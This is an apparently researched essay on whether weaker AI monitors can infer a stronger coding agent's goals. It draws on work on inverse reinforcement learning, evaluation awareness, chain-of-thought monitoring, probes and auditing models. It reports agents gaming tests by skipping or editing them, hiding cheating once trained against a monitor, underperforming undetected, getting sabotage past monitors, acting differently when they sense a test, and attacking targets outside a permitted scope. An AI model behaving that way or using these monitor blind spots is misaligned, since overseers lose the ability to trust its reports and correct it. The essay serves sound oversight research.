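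Armstrong and Mindermann worry about an AI that infers a person's goal in order to serve it. Confusing *R* with −*R* would be disastrous for such an AI. By contrast, the firm monitoring its agent would have little need to know the agent's goal if it knew what the agent would do in every situation. The ambiguity between *R* and −*R* matters to the firm because it knows only part of the agent's policy, and because the policy changes with training. An agent that wants broken code but is bad at producing it may look like a good programmer today. If further training improves its planning without changing its goal, it will start producing broken code.

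### Mistakes and moves the monitor does not understand

To infer an agent's goal from an action, a monitor has to know what the action does and which alternatives would have served each possible goal better. A monitor weaker than the agent is less likely to know either. Similarly, a novice who watches a grandmaster give up a queen may not know whether it was a blunder or the start of a winning attack. If a coding agent removes a cache that made a program faster, a weaker monitor may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake, noticed that the cache returns old data when two customers save at once, or wants the program to fail when many people use it.

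In the worked example, the firm planted the faulty test and told the monitor what a special case would look like. Suppose the monitor now has to recognise special cases by itself and is right 70% of the time. Each report of a special case then multiplies the odds that the agent wants passing tests by 1.9, compared with 7.4 for a monitor that is always right. Three reports raise the probability from 1% to only 6%, instead of 80%. The monitor needs ten reports to get past 80%, and if it is right only half the time, no number of reports is enough.

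Even this calculation assumes the monitor knows its own accuracy and its mistakes are independent. If the agent often uses a technique that the monitor always mistakes for a special case, each use will make the monitor more confident in the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann do not study weak observers, so the claim that a capability gap makes their problem worse is an argument from their framework, not one of their results.

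### When the assumed rule is wrong

A monitor has to assume some rule about how goals lead to actions, and the rule will probably be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a rule a behavioural model. They point out that a complete model of human behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, while most methods assume that people choose optimally apart from some noise. Researchers have built more realistic models, such as models of people who dislike risk, but Skalse and Abate do not expect any model to be free of error. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

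*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that that depends on the model. The assumption that an agent always chooses optimally is not robust to any error, but the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an agent is exponentially more likely to choose better options, is robust to many kinds. The coding example uses this model and helps show why allowing for mistakes makes inference more robust. If the monitor assumed that the agent never made mistakes, a single accidental special case would permanently rule out the goal of writing correct code. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, it only makes that goal less likely, and later evidence can reverse the change.

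Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others (2021), which confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward but found that making the models more accurate could reduce those errors. They also cite a result by Freedman and others (2020) that an observer who is wrong about which options the agent had can, in some cases, make catastrophic errors. This is a particular problem for weak monitors, since a more capable agent will have options that the monitor has not identified. For example, if the agent leaves a test failing when it could have fixed the code in a clever way, a monitor that has not identified the fix may credit the agent with honesty.

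Learning the behavioural model from data is also difficult. In 2019, Shah and others tried to learn the model and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate, they found significant practical challenges. Learning both at once is also a problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't determine both.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would suffice, but they do not prove it. For the coding agent, it may be enough to assume that the agent is more likely to do what serves its goal than what defeats it. Even this modest assumption rules out the perverse agent.

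The firm can also test an agent's competence more directly than an observer can usually test a person's. It can tell the agent to win a game or speed up a program, and measure how often it succeeds. If the agent can do nearly everything it is told to do in some area, incompetence is a poor explanation for its behaviour there. But an agent that holds back will look less competent than it is, and the monitor can score only tasks whose results it can check.

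### Unknown beliefs

An agent's behaviour may fit more than one goal even when its competence is not in doubt. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that goes with it.

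*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well an observer can predict an agent whose beliefs are unknown. The main results assume that the observer can measure the outcome the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent always makes the decision it expects to turn out best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

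The agent makes its predictions with a world model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. The observer knows how often each result follows each decision, but does not know the equations.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0), and blood pressure also takes the values 1 and 0. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer cannot tell which type a patient is. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the outcomes under treatment 0 and treatment 1.

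| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model A | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

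In ordinary practice, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. If the AI knows nothing else about a patient, it prescribes treatment 1 whichever model it has learned. Suppose the patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. An AI with model A expects success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0.

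The observer cannot tell which AI it is watching, because both models fit the existing data perfectly. The models make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ only in what they predict for the other patients if the drug changed their blood pressure, and the data contain no such cases.

The coding agent could present the same difficulty. Suppose it has learned that old modules rarely lead to complaints. It might believe that they are reliable, or that hardly anyone uses them. If the firm then sends all its customers to an old module, an agent that believes old modules are reliable will leave it alone, but one that believes they are rarely used will test it thoroughly. A monitor that sees the agent leave a fragile module untested might conclude that the agent does not care about correct code, when the agent has only misjudged the module.

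### When an observer can rule something out

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can be certain that the agent will not make a particular decision. Suppose that somebody fixes a variable *Z*, such as blood pressure, at the value *z*. The agent also sees some context *c*, such as the patient's age. For each decision *d*, the observer takes three numbers from the existing data:

- *a* is the share of cases with context *c* in which *Z* was already *z*.
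- *b* is the share of cases in which *Z* had some other value.
- *m* is the average outcome, between 0 and 1, in the cases counted by *a*.

These numbers put limits on the outcome that the agent could expect from *d*:

lowest(*d*) = *am* / (*a* + *b*)

highest(*d*) = (*am* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

The lowest value supposes that every case in which *Z* had to change goes badly, and the highest that every such case goes well. The observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if there is another decision *d* for which

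lowest(*d*) > highest(*d*\*)

In the medical example without any context, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 for all. The AI could therefore expect a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 from treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1 from treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The result would be different if 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. The lowest possible success rate for treatment 1 would be 0.72 and the highest for treatment 0 would be 0.28, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

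If the decision does not affect *Z*, the formulas imply that an observer can rule something out only if *Z* already had the value *z* in more than half of the cases. This condition is hard for the firm to meet because faulty tests are rare in ordinary work. A record of that work therefore cannot guarantee anything about what the agent will do when somebody makes a test faulty.

Experiments can partly overcome these limits. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can predict more if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has fixed some variables, and the observer has data from those environments. A planted faulty test is an experiment of this kind. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data it has from before the change.

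Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the table, a treatment's smallest possible advantage is the smallest amount by which its expected success rate could exceed the other treatment's. The observer can rule out the other treatment only if this number is above zero.

| Assumption about the medical AI | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
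|---|---|---|
| It predicts ordinary cases exactly and pursues the measured outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predictions may be wrong by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a substitute with no known connection to the measured outcome | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the monitor does not know the agent's goal, so it cannot be certain of anything about the agent's decisions in the new environment. The limit on inferring beliefs is therefore less severe when the observer already knows the goal, but the goal is usually what a monitor is trying to find out.

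However, the theorem only limits what a monitor can know for certain. A monitor that has good reason to think model A more likely than model B can still make a useful prediction, and Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the causes at work can narrow the limits further. The monitor also may not need to predict the agent's exact decision, because ruling out the few dangerous decisions is enough for safety.

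### An agent that reacts to being tested

Planted tests can help with unknown goals and unknown beliefs, but only if the agent treats them like real work. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers agents that may treat them differently. An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any cue correlated with being tested, even if it does not understand that it is in a test. The cue could be the wording of a prompt, or customers' names that all look invented. The agent may behave differently because doing so serves its goal, or only because unfamiliar inputs confuse it, and a monitor that sees only the tests cannot tell which.

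Let θ be a hypothesis that specifies how the agent would behave in every situation, and let *E* be a testing procedure. The indistinguishability set of θ under *E* contains every hypothesis that predicts the same test observations as θ, with the same probabilities. Suppose θ is the hypothesis that the coding agent always leaves faulty tests failing. If the customers' names look invented in every test in *E*, the set also includes the hypothesis that the agent leaves faulty tests failing only when the names look invented. Passing the tests in *E* is evidence that the true hypothesis is in this set, but it cannot show which one it is.

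Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite number of situations, that agents can respond to cues that they are being tested, and that two hypotheses agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. No test within the procedure can then distinguish the two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so each test record is equally likely under either one.

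The theorem is not surprising, because its last assumption already includes almost all of the conclusion. The more interesting question is whether real agents can satisfy that assumption.

Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the idea with a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in tests, but only half the time in actual use. A robust agent always avoids the lava, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the tests and the conditional agent 0.008%. In actual use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

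Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label for messages announcing an evaluation and another for messages announcing real use. The correct label did not depend on the user's request. With the original messages, the model gave the right label for every request in a set it had not seen in training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the messages without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and gave no valid label in two thirds of cases.

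The experiment shows that ordinary training on about 1,500 examples can produce a model that behaves differently in tests. This weakens the hope that training will always avoid such policies because they are complicated. But Santos-Grueiro trained this behaviour deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident. The failure with reworded messages also suggests that the model had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to tests in general. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed the problem quickly.

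Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests indispensable for measuring what systems can do and for finding failures, and notes that good behaviour in a test does not imply deception. The tests provide necessary but insufficient evidence that an agent is aligned.

### How different can behaviour be outside the test?

An agent can act on a cue only as far as the cue is informative. If half of all cases are tests, Santos-Grueiro shows that

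*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest possible difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use. *I* is the mutual information between the cue and the situation, which measures how much the cue reveals about whether the agent is being tested.

If a yes-or-no cue lets the coding agent tell tests from real work correctly 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and *V* is at most about 0.1. An agent that special-cased 2% of the faulty tests the firm planted could then special-case at most about 12% of those it met in real work. If the cue is always right, *I* is about 0.69 and the formula gives no useful limit. The firm should therefore make its tests as similar to real work as it can, for example by using copies of real tasks.

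This does not help much with rare, serious acts. Suppose a cue appears in one real case in a thousand and never in a test. By the same measure, the cue reveals almost nothing (*I* is about 0.0003), but an agent could use it to do something harmful in those real cases and never in a test. The firm would have to find the cue and add it to its tests, or use evidence other than behaviour, such as the model's internal activations, which Santos-Grueiro recommends.

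### Which problems grow with the capability gap?

All three theorems apply however capable the observer is, because they limit what any observer can infer from the evidence. A monitor far more capable than its agent would still need an assumption about the agent's competence to tell *R* from −*R*. It also could not use the data to tell model A from model B, or detect a conditional agent in a test where the agent behaves perfectly.

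A weaker monitor will probably face further difficulties, but none of these papers measures how they change with the capability gap. For example, it may struggle to tell the agent's mistakes from moves that the monitor does not understand. It may also not know which variables are in the agent's world model. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer has data on all of them except the hidden factors. A weaker monitor might not know that it should record blood pressure, and then it could not calculate the limits.

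Tests may also become easier to recognise as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent can probably pick up subtler cues, and a weaker monitor that writes the tests may not notice the cues it has left. Santos-Grueiro points out that the problem could disappear for agents too simple to respond to context. This suggests that capability matters, but the experiment used only one model.

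A larger capability gap between agent and monitor could make one part of the problem easier. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so the monitor can more safely assume that it acts competently. If the agent keeps producing bad results on tasks well within its ability, the monitor has more reason to suspect that they are intentional. This helps only when the monitor can recognise a bad result, so it will be more useful for planted tests than for code the monitor does not understand.

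Starace and Soule's experiment with characters in a dungeon comes closest to measuring the effect of the capability gap between observer and agent. Classifiers trained on one model did much worse on a far larger one, but they also did much worse on two models of about the original size, so much of the loss seems to come from switching to an unfamiliar model, whatever its size. To isolate the effect of the capability gap, researchers would have to vary the sizes of the observer and the agent separately, using agents from one model family and training them to have known goals.

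## What reasoning traces and model internals add

When a coding agent does badly on a task, its code may not show whether it made a mistake or held back on purpose. Its chain of thought might, because agents sometimes state their intentions there. The agent's activations could reveal more, but they are harder to interpret.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that closely resembles the software firm's situation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a far more capable reasoning model during its training. The agent had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. It found two ways of cheating that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Both left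 recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find the cases with a text search and count how many each monitor had caught.

| Monitor | What it saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% |

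When GPT-4o could read the agent's reasoning, it missed 5% of the hacks instead of 40%. It also raised roughly twice as many flags for things other than these two hacks, although some of those flags caught other kinds of cheating. GPT-4o was a much worse programmer than the agent, so this is good evidence that a weaker monitor can catch a stronger agent cheating.

However, GPT-4o-mini caught far fewer hacks with the reasoning than GPT-4o did without it. A monitor apparently needs a certain level of ability to benefit much from the extra text. Baker and colleagues are cautious about this result because GPT-4o-mini often failed to give any verdict. It may have struggled with long prompts and instructions, which would be easier to fix than an inability to recognise cheating.

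The two hacks were also easy to catch, since a text search finds every instance. The monitor did find subtler ones, such as placeholder code in places that the tests hardly covered, and it flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. In programming tasks, the researchers found few hacks that the monitor had missed, but that count leaves out any hack that they missed too.

In two examples of missed hacks, the monitor, GPT-4o, saw what the agent did but excused it. It excused one because the agent had also written some correct code, and the other because it judged that the agent had skipped tests only for optional features. Showing the monitor more information would not have helped in either case, but a stricter prompt or a vote among several verdicts might have.

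Stronger monitors also did better in tests where agents had to complete a hidden side task, such as installing an unsafe package, during ordinary software work. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, agents escaped notice more often the more their ability exceeded the monitor's. With GPT-5 as the agent, seeing the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors saw just a summary of that model's reasoning. Full reasoning also makes transcripts longer, which is a problem for weak monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of the transcripts.

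*Thinking Out Loud* tried an even weaker monitor, a model with 2 billion parameters. It read the reasoning and messages of models that had been told to conceal a failing transmission while selling a used car. The researchers checked 60 of its alerts and judged 50 correct. For the two larger sellers, 90% and 95% of the alerts were correct, compared with 65% for a seller the same size as the monitor. That seller's conversations were sometimes incoherent.

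The monitor raised 179 alerts in 100 negotiations with the small seller, but only 83 to 108 with the larger ones. The paper suggests that the larger models' reasoning may have overwhelmed the monitor or hidden the deception better. False alarms explain part of the difference. If the checked alerts are typical, about 116 of the 179 were correct, compared with roughly 75 to 97 for the larger sellers. The researchers did not measure how much deception the monitor missed, so the remaining difference could also be because the larger models lied less often.

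Even a correct alert did not always help. With one medium-sized buyer, alerts raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41%. But the smallest buyer accepted a deal more than half the time despite the warnings.

### What makes reasoning readable

Baker and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a monitor may learn nothing from an agent's reasoning. The reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out the relevant information, and illegible if it includes the information in a form the monitor cannot understand. For example, reasoning in French is illegible to a monitor that reads only English but legible to one that also reads French.

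Legibility therefore depends on the monitor. If a stronger monitor finds a hack that a weaker one missed in the same transcript, the transcript contained enough information to detect it, as was the case for most of the hacks that GPT-4o-mini missed. If every available monitor misses a hack, the text may be unfaithful, or all the monitors may be too weak to interpret it.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured two similar properties in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The scores describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need to test models that are trying to evade a monitor.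 A monitor weaker than the scoring model might also understand less of the text.

Training can lead an agent to write down that it is about to cheat. Language models learn from human writing, so the reasoning that helps them most is likely to be in ordinary language. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning leads to reward. For example, an agent that writes that a feature looks hard and that it could skip some tests is more likely to skip them. If skipping them earns a reward, training reinforces both the written reasoning and the cheating.

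*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that tests of reasoning often fail to distinguish whether a model writes out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise or only because it tends to. The difference matters most when an agent wants to hide something, because it could leave out any reasoning it doesn't need to write down. A monitor should therefore be most useful against complicated plans, which are more likely to require written reasoning, and least useful against simple acts, such as changing one line of a test.

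### Training against the monitor

Since the monitor catches so many hacks, the firm might want to penalise the agent whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tested this with a less capable agent on similar coding tasks. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits.

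When trained normally, the agent cheated more and more but was open about it in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case. The researchers then trained another agent that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent's reasoning discussed sensible fixes and files to check, and then the agent edited a test to make it pass.

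The monitor in this experiment could not see the agent's actions, where an edited test would have been easy to spot. The result therefore shows that training can make the reasoning worthless as evidence, but not that such training would defeat a monitor that also reads the code. More complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without writing about them, but Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

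The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter that rejected flagged solutions, with the agent allowed up to 32 attempts. Even with this filter, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions early in training without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly. The researchers could see this because they measured cheating separately, whereas a firm that relied on the monitor alone would only see the flags disappear.

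Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping strong training pressure off the reasoning, even if the resulting agent is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. They call this tradeoff a monitorability tax. Even a firm that accepts this tradeoff could put slight pressure on the reasoning by accident. If it fixes only the loopholes its monitor flags, the agent can keep earning rewards from those the monitor misses. The researchers found no evidence of this effect in their own training.

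In a nested chain, the firm should not fix a failed agent by retraining it until a monitor that reads its reasoning stops flagging it. The firm might then promote an agent that has only learned to leave what the monitor flags out of its written reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security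 and safety restrictions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often leaves out information the monitor needs. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned for longer. Some of the difference came from wording. In one set of coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as a normal way of organising code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment, but a monitor that cannot assess the code itself would probably be less likely to recognise the workaround from Astra's description.

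Astra's actions, by contrast, revealed more than Sol's. In one group of tests, though, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation, not because it was more open. A monitor that saw both actions and reasoning still did worse on Astra overall.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was judging a model of its own ability in one case and a more capable model in the other. This capability gap could explain part of the decline, in addition to the changes in what Astra writes. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests with a monitor as capable as Astra.

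Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the hope that dangerous plans will need written reasoning.

Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. If that is right, avoiding the mistake in Baker and colleagues' experiment is not enough to keep reasoning readable.

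OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in the model's architecture do not explain its greater control. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes outside experts' separate concern about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The experts worried less about the readability of Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models might reason entirely in a form that people cannot read.

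### What a trace reveals about motive

Reasoning is most useful when several motives would explain the same action. In one case reported by Baker and colleagues, an agent had to write a verification function and made it always report success. Judging by the code alone, this could have been a placeholder that the agent forgot to replace. But in its reasoning, the agent had noted that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result. This makes an honest mistake very unlikely, but it does not show whether the agent wanted passing tests for their own sake or for the approval that would follow.

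OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a less certain case from AISI's tests. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra might have misunderstood the limits, knowingly ignored them, or thought they did not matter because nothing was real.

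The reasoning makes the first explanation unlikely. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra considered the scope every time. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it recognised the messages as automated.

The other two explanations are harder to separate. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are not real, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI does not yet know how much this belief influences Astra's actions and is running more experiments. The belief would not be reassuring by itself, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real environments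 as simulated before exceeding their limits.

The traces in this case showed some of the agent's beliefs that could not be inferred from its behaviour, but they did not show how those beliefs were connected to its actions. A monitor could look for that connection by changing what the agent believes and watching whether it acts differently. This test would need an environment convincing enough that Astra would not recognise it as artificial.

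A monitor can also learn from an agent's reasoning that a clean test result means little. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given Astra's rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard its low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. The firm could throw out every test in which its agent mentions being tested, but the agent may have recognised some of the remaining tests without writing it down.

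### Reading the agent's internals

Activations include everything that goes into an agent's output, whether or not the agent writes it down, but their meaning varies from model to model. Baker and colleagues point out that the word "elephant" means much the same in any model's reasoning, while two models may represent the idea internally in completely different ways. A monitor therefore needs only a prompt to read another model's reasoning, but it needs a tool made for that model to read its activations.

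One such tool is a probe, a small network that learns to predict some fact from another model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The probes used the activations to reconstruct the model's internal map of what each square contained. They were right for around 70% of squares and located the agent and the goal only approximately.

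On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. An observer could not have told the difference from behaviour alone.

That figure probably overstates how much the map explains. The agent had only four possible moves, so even an arbitrary map would make some wrong moves look sensible. Across all moves, the agent's choices also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers attribute this partly to reducing a blurred map to one location each for the agent and the goal. When they altered the activations, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They found information that matched the agent's behaviour, but did not establish that it caused the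 behaviour.

The researchers had also told the agent which square to reach, so the probe recovered what the agent believed about the grid without having to discover its goal. Another experiment in the study shows how hard discovering a goal could be. The researchers placed a key in a grid with no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions, but an observer might conclude that the agent wanted keys.

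A probe is about as harmless as a monitor can be, since it only turns numbers into a prediction, but it is hard to train. In the grid study, the researchers knew what was in every square, so they could correct the probe's predictions during training. The firm doesn't know its agent's goals, so it can't make the same corrections. It would also probably need a new probe after every promotion, because the next agent's activations would be different.

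### Models trained to audit other models

An auditor looking for a hidden objective has to guess what the objective might be and find a situation that reveals it. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a model specifically for this work. The model would turn a question about an agent into a short program that runs an experiment, then search for inputs that give a particular result.

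One of the programs tests whether an agent has a goal that it would not admit to. It takes a possible goal and a type of task, generates tasks of that type, and gives them to the agent. A second model judges how often the agent's replies advance the goal. The program then asks the agent directly whether it is pursuing the goal, and the judge decides how often it denies this. The auditor has to estimate

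*P*(goal, task type | advances the goal > 60%, denies it > 60%)

For the coding agent, the goal might be to pass tests even when its code is incorrect, and the task type might be repositories with one faulty test. This is Bayesian inference about goals, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the auditor can choose new experiments and does not need to start with a short list of goals.

To train the auditor, Transluce would collect about 100,000 such programs, many based on published experiments, and run each with about 10,000 inputs, giving roughly a billion examples. The auditor would learn to predict any part of an experiment from the rest, including which inputs led to a known result.

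Rare behaviour needs a more deliberate search, so Transluce would add reinforcement learning. Suppose the auditor wants prompts *x* that lead the agent to give responses *y* showing some behaviour. It proposes a distribution *Q* over prompts and responses, and its reward is the average over that distribution of

log *P*₀(*x*) + log *P*(*y*|*x*) − log *Q*(*x*, *y*) + λ*J*(*x*, *y*)

The first term favours natural prompts, the second favours responses the agent is likely to give to them, and the third favours variety. *J* is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of *J*. An auditor therefore loses reward if it forces the behaviour with a contrived prompt. Behaviour produced that way is weak evidence of what the agent would ordinarily do.

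The proposal has no results yet. It would begin with about 10,000 examples and auditors of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and continue to millions of examples and about 100 billion parameters only if the earlier stages worked.

Its main attraction is that checking a finding should be much easier than making one. If the auditor says that the agent hides a goal on a certain type of task, a person can run the program and read the replies. Transluce also argues that the training data can never be wrong, because each result comes from running a program. The data does record what the program printed, but the program may not measure what its author intended. For example, an agent that does not know its own goal would honestly deny having it if asked. The judge in the example, Qwen3-32B, could also miss the significance of a stronger agent's code, as any weak monitor could.

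Tests for deliberate underperformance have a similar weakness. In Transluce's example, a program compares the agent's work on tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. An agent that recognises both versions as tests could do equally badly on both, so the program would find no difference.

### Can a weak monitor use these tools unaided?

A weak monitor needs the least help when it reads the agent's reasoning. GPT-4o did this with one general prompt, the first the researchers tried. But the method works only while the agent reasons in language the monitor can follow. If that language drifted, another copy of the agent might still understand it and could explain it to the monitor. Baker and colleagues note that the developers would then have to rule out collusion between the copies.

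A weak monitor using internals and audits would rely on others for most of the work. People would have to give it access to the activations, collect labelled examples, train the probe and check that it still works on the current agent. The monitor could then use the probe's output without being able to build a probe itself, but it would be less able to detect when the probe had stopped working.

A trained auditor could take over more of this work, but it might be much more capable than the monitor, and the firm would then need a reason to trust it too. The firm needs little trust to accept a positive finding. If the auditor reports that the agent special-cases faulty tests and denies doing so, the monitor can rerun the experiment and the firm can inspect the code. But when the auditor reports finding no hidden goal, the monitor has no example to check and would have to rely on the auditor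 having searched well and reported honestly.

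## When a clean record justifies making the agent the next monitor

Promotion rests on a negative finding. The firm's monitor has watched the coding agent for some time and found nothing wrong, and the firm now wants that agent to monitor a stronger one. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The monitor found nothing wrong.
2. If the agent had a bad goal, the monitor would probably have found something.
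3. The agent therefore probably has no bad goal.
4. The firm can therefore trust it to judge other agents.

Step 3 follows from the first two unless a bad goal was very likely to begin with. Steps 2 and 4 are weaker, because step 2 assumes that an agent with a bad goal would have acted on it while the monitor was watching, and step 4 assumes that good conduct in one job is evidence of how the agent will behave in another.

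### What 100 clean episodes show

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden bad goal. An agent with such a goal acts on it in 5% of its episodes (an episode is one task from start to finish), and the monitor catches half of these acts. The monitor then has a 2.5% chance of catching a bad agent in any one episode, and a chance of 0.975^100, or about 8%, of catching nothing in 100 episodes. If good agents always have a clean record, the chance of a bad goal after 100 clean episodes is

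(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9) = 0.9%

Now suppose a bad agent would recognise 90% of the watched episodes and behave well in them. Only ten of the 100 episodes could then reveal anything, so it would have a 78% chance of a clean record, and a clean record would lower the chance of a bad goal only to about 8%. If it would recognise every watched episode, a clean record reveals nothing about the agent's goal.

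| Watched episodes that a bad agent recognises | Chance of a bad goal after 100 clean episodes | Chance of at least one wrong promotion in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 8% | 28% |
| All | 10% | 34% |

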